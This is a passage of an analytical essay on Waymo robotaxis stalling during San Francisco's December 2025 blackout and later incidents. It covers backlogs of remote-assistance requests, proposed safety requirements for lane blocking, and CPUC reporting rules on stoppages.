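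The 1,593 stops came from a fleet of 829 cars, an average of about two per car, so it is impossible that more than 1,500 cars stalled, as some accounts report. Waymo also points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or another stationary vehicle. Still, at two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

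### How the backlog grew

Waymo has not published how many requests it received per minute, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the cars send 90 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 70. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. A new request then waits about nine minutes (600/70).

| Requests a minute | Queue after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
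|---|---|---|
| 60 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 80 | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| 90 | 600 | 8.6 minutes |
| 110 | 1,200 | 17.1 minutes |

A company that tests its remote service with 60 requests a minute will find nothing wrong. If its fleet then grows by half but its staff does not, the same kind of outage will produce 90 requests a minute. Lower demand may explain why Waymo's confirmation checks worked in smaller outages, as the company says they did.

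The calculation overestimates long backlogs because a waiting car sends no further requests. The queue eventually levels off, as in the earlier example in which 180 of 300 cars were stopped at signals.

Suspending the service does not empty the queue right away either, because cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark signals. If they send 60 requests a minute, the queue of 600 shrinks by only ten a minute and takes an hour to clear. This would help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although some callers may have been reporting cars that had stopped earlier.

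### Waymo's account and the city's objections

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes its incident manager, Sam Cooper, on the company's communication with the city: "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard." According to The Voice of San Francisco, Cooper also explained that Waymo had not paused the service sooner because its practice is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress.

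Waymo changed its cars and its operations. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals sets off an alert. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a product director who said that cars in a region-wide outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

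City officials wanted firmer commitments. They asked the state to make operators write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about the plans and rehearse them with those agencies. The fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software. Cooper could not commit to that at the hearing. In its filing, Waymo had argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the state's current rule-making to address.

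Safety researcher Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In Fortune's report, he argues that Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), another safety expert, Missy Cummings, says that companies' use of remote help needs regulation.

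Koopman's description fits the backlog. The cars did what their designers intended, and more staff or an earlier pause would have shortened the queue. But the designers had also decided that a car should wait for an answer however long it took. Waymo's remedy was to make the cars ask less often, which suggests that this decision mattered. Requirements should therefore cover the car, the fleet and the company that runs it.

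### Earlier warnings

The blackout was unusually large, but the city had seen similar problems before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Driverless cars from General Motors' Cruise and from Waymo had also been stopping unexpectedly in 2022 and 2023. In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* counted almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began, and about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. Stops lasted from minutes to hours. The incident count combines both companies and includes driving errors as well as stops, so it doesn't show how often Cruise's cars got stuck.

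Those incidents were spread over many months, whereas the blackout stopped many cars on the same evening. A small recovery team can handle 600 stranded cars in a year, but not 60 in an hour. The same presentation listed traffic signal outages among the situations in which driverless cars needed to respond better to people directing traffic. So signal outages were a known problem more than two years before the blackout, even if nobody had worked out how they would affect a much larger fleet.

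### Writing the requirements that were missing

A car waiting for an answer at a dark signal satisfies all three of the original safety rules, just as the parked car does. The blackout suggests at least five further requirements.

**Time stopped in a lane.** Let "blocking" mean that a car is stationary in a traffic lane for any reason other than a red light, a queue or an instruction from an officer. With time in minutes, the requirement is

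□(blocking → ◇[0, 3] ¬blocking).

The three-minute limit matches the earlier entry for a dark signal, which gives the car two minutes at the line and one to get out of the way. A witness told Fortune about five Waymo cars crowding one junction. If four of them were queuing behind the fifth, only the fifth would count as blocking under the exception for queues. The exception should not apply when the vehicle at the head of the queue belongs to the same fleet. The developers also need a limit on total blocking time, such as five minutes in any 20. Otherwise, a car could pass by rolling forward a metre every three minutes.

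If 100 cars each block a lane for two and a half minutes at the same time, every car meets its own time limit, but traffic in the district stops. A fleet-wide requirement might be that no more than five cars block lanes in the same district at once, and that the company stop sending cars into the district when the count reaches three. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the fleet, because a 2% limit would let 16 cars block lanes in a fleet of 800 and 60 in a fleet of 3,000, even though the streets are the same.

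**No answer from remote staff.** A car that asks for help must receive an answer or begin a fallback within a minute:

□(needs help → ◇[0, 1] (answer ∨ fallback)).

The clock should start when the car detects that it needs help. If it started when the request reached the remote centre, it would never start for a car without a phone signal. The fallback must also work without the remote staff or the network.

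Testers can check this requirement without predicting a blackout. They disconnect the car from the remote centre, send it on an ordinary trip and wait until it tries to send the centre a question. The car fails the test if it then waits for an answer indefinitely.

California now requires calls from first responders to be answered within 30 seconds. The company should test whether its hotline can meet this limit when many calls arrive at once, because the hotline is busiest when the cars are having the most problems.

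After a company suspends its service, all its cars must be out of the traffic lanes within a set time, such as 30 minutes. Without this limit, the company could announce a suspension and leave its cars in the lanes.

Developers should check each new requirement against the failure that prompted it, since a requirement that the failing fleet would have met does not rule out that failure.

| Requirement | What happened in the blackout |
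|---|---|
| No car blocks a lane for more than three minutes | A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes |
| No more than five cars block lanes in a district | A quarter of the 42 reported incidents involved several cars, but the largest number is not public |
| An answer or a fallback within a minute | Cars stayed at junctions until remote staff replied |
| Hotline calls answered within 30 seconds | One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold |
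| Lanes clear within 30 minutes of a suspension | Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension at 5:55 |

The fleet clearly failed the first and fourth of these, and almost certainly the third and fifth. Waymo has not released the location data needed to tell whether the fleet exceeded the limit of five cars.

None of the five requirements mentions a power cut. Developers often write a fix for the event that just happened, such as "cross dark signals without asking during a regional blackout". That may be a good instruction for the software, but a requirement that limits blocked lanes also covers blockages with causes nobody has thought of yet.

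### The July gridlock and the November floods

The next test came on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Many people in the area reported losing phone service.

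Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. This is the same weakness as in December, but nobody has published evidence that a backlog of requests for remote help caused the July gridlock. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which would have held up human drivers too.

If communications or staffing did contribute, the changes made after the blackout might not have helped. An alert triggered by requests about dark signals would not go off while the signals were working, and marking a region as blacked out would not help in a traffic jam. A limit on the number of cars blocking lanes would apply in both a blackout and a traffic jam.

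The flat batteries reveal another missing requirement. Suppose a stationary car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. With 9 kilowatt-hours left, it can stand for three hours before it can no longer move out of the way. A reserve based only on the distance to the depot would not cover such a delay, because a car two kilometres away needs very little energy for the drive. Cars should be required to head for the depot while they still have enough energy for both the drive and the longest plausible delay.

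On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams. The car on Oak Street was right not to drive into the water, but it stopped in a bad place. It would have met a requirement only to stay out of floods, but would have violated the three-minute limit if it stayed there longer than that.

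The company reacted faster than it had in December. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. On 23 November, it acted before anything had gone wrong. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped service at 4 a.m. because forecasters expected storms and very high tides.

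| Event | When Waymo paused its service |
|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | Nearly five hours after the power failed, and about an hour after requests surged |
| Floods, 18 November 2026 | During the storm, with a reduced fleet and some cars already stuck |
| Storm forecast, 23 November 2026 | Before the bad weather arrived |

This suggests that Waymo learned Koopman's lesson about pausing early. It is weaker evidence that the cars have improved, because cars that are off the road cannot get stuck in a flood. Pausing was reasonable on 23 November, when officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. But an earthquake gives no warning, and the cars will then need to get off the streets by themselves.

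### Fewer serious crashes and more blocked streets

At the March hearing, Waymo said its own comparison showed that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did. This can be true even though the same cars delayed an ambulance and two fire crews, because a crash rate doesn't measure delays to emergency services.

Suppose human drivers would have 25 serious crashes over a certain distance. Waymo's cars, with 88% fewer, would have three. Suppose the cars also hold up three emergency vehicles over that distance. If a patient gets worse in a delayed ambulance, the crash rate would not include that injury, and it would stay the same even if the cars held up 30 ambulances.

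In this example, the benefit of avoiding 22 serious crashes could easily outweigh the harm of three delays. A regulator who banned the cars because of the delays might cause more injuries than the ban prevented. But the company can shorten the delays without giving up the better crash record, so that record doesn't justify failing to shorten them.

A crash rate is also an average, mostly over ordinary days when cars have accidents one at a time. The blackout affected hundreds of cars at once. Years of good driving are little evidence of what a fleet will do after an earthquake, when many cars may stop in the same hour on the streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

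### What operators must report

After the incidents of 2022 and 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, began to require reports on stoppages. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a stoppage event as one in which the car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and remains stopped for a specified time. That time is counted from when the car stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason.

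Each quarter, companies report fleet-wide figures for stops of 30 seconds or more, including the average and median time to resolve a stop and the share that needed manual removal. For each stop of two minutes or more in passenger service, they also report the time, the location and how it ended, and must state whether the car was blocking a traffic lane, a junction, public transport or first responders.

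The commission had to choose between different definitions. Its staff had proposed a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only stops that required someone to retrieve the car. San Francisco thought even a report of every call for remote help could be useful. Under the companies' proposal, the blackout would have produced about 64 reports instead of 1,593.

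The condition about outside assistance is still a weakness. Waymo objects that without an expert review of each stop, one can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. This is a fair objection to the definition, but the commission could still collect the data by dropping the condition and counting every stop that blocks a lane for longer than the limit. The car's position and speed records would show these stops.

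The restriction to passenger service may leave another gap. The commission describes passenger service as the time when a car is waiting for a booking, driving to collect a passenger or carrying one. This may exclude an empty car that blocks a street on its way to the depot after a suspension, although the city received most of its reports after the suspension.

The Department of Motor Vehicles' "vehicle immobilization" reports would cover even less of an evening like this, because at most about 64 of the 1,593 stops would qualify.

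### What Waymo withheld

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the 1,593 stops but said it was keeping its confidentiality claim for other stoppage data. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted before anyone took corrective action, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

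At the city's hearing in March, Waymo again declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company also would not give its ratio of remote operators to cars or a date for increasing its capacity. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators and about 3,000 cars nationwide. That is about 43 cars for each operator, but capacity in an emergency depends on how many operators are working at the time.

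The commission receives details that San Francisco does not. The city has asked it to reject confidentiality claims for stoppages on public roads, so that local agencies can see where cars stopped and for how long. Waymo says that the existing procedure for such claims is adequate and that an industry-wide rule-making is the wrong place to decide them.

A company may have a good commercial reason to keep its staffing ratio private. It has much less reason to withhold where a stop happened and how long it lasted, because anyone on the pavement can see both.

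### The rates a regulator would need

A total of 1,593 stops is hard to judge without knowing how far the cars drove. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, but many of the stops may have happened elsewhere, so the ratio of about 23 stops per 100 crossings is not a failure rate for dark signals.

Stops per mile would allow a fair comparison. If one company has 100 stops in a million miles and another has 50 in 100,000, the second has half as many stops but five times the rate. The California Legislature's 2024 bill *CA AB3061* would have put miles travelled and unplanned stops in the same quarterly report and required the state to publish the data. It did not become law.

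A rate per mile counts a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop the same, so a regulator also needs to know how long cars blocked traffic. The average duration can hide the worst cases. Suppose 1,529 of the stops had lasted three minutes each and the other 64 an hour each. The median would be three minutes and the average a little over five. The total of about 140 hours and a count of stops longer than 15 minutes would both reveal the problem.

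| Measure | What it reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per 10,000 miles | How often the cars get stuck | How long they stay and what they block |
| Minutes of blocked traffic per 10,000 miles | The total obstruction | Whether an ambulance was behind the car |
| Emergency vehicles delayed per million miles | The most dangerous obstructions | Near misses, and delays that nobody recorded |
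| Most cars blocking lanes at once | Failures that affect the whole fleet | Frequent single stops |

The last measure is a maximum because a yearly rate would average one bad evening over the whole year. If a fleet drives ten million miles in a year, 1,593 stops in one evening add only 1.6 stops per 10,000 miles, so the company could still report a low rate if the rest of its year was good.

Neither the company nor the city can count delayed emergency vehicles on its own. A car's records may show that it blocked a lane at 5:20 p.m. but not that an ambulance turned back a street away. SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records are incomplete too, because dispatchers and drivers prioritize the emergency over paperwork. A regulator could match the times and places of the cars' stops with the routes of emergency vehicles, then ask the crews about each overlap.
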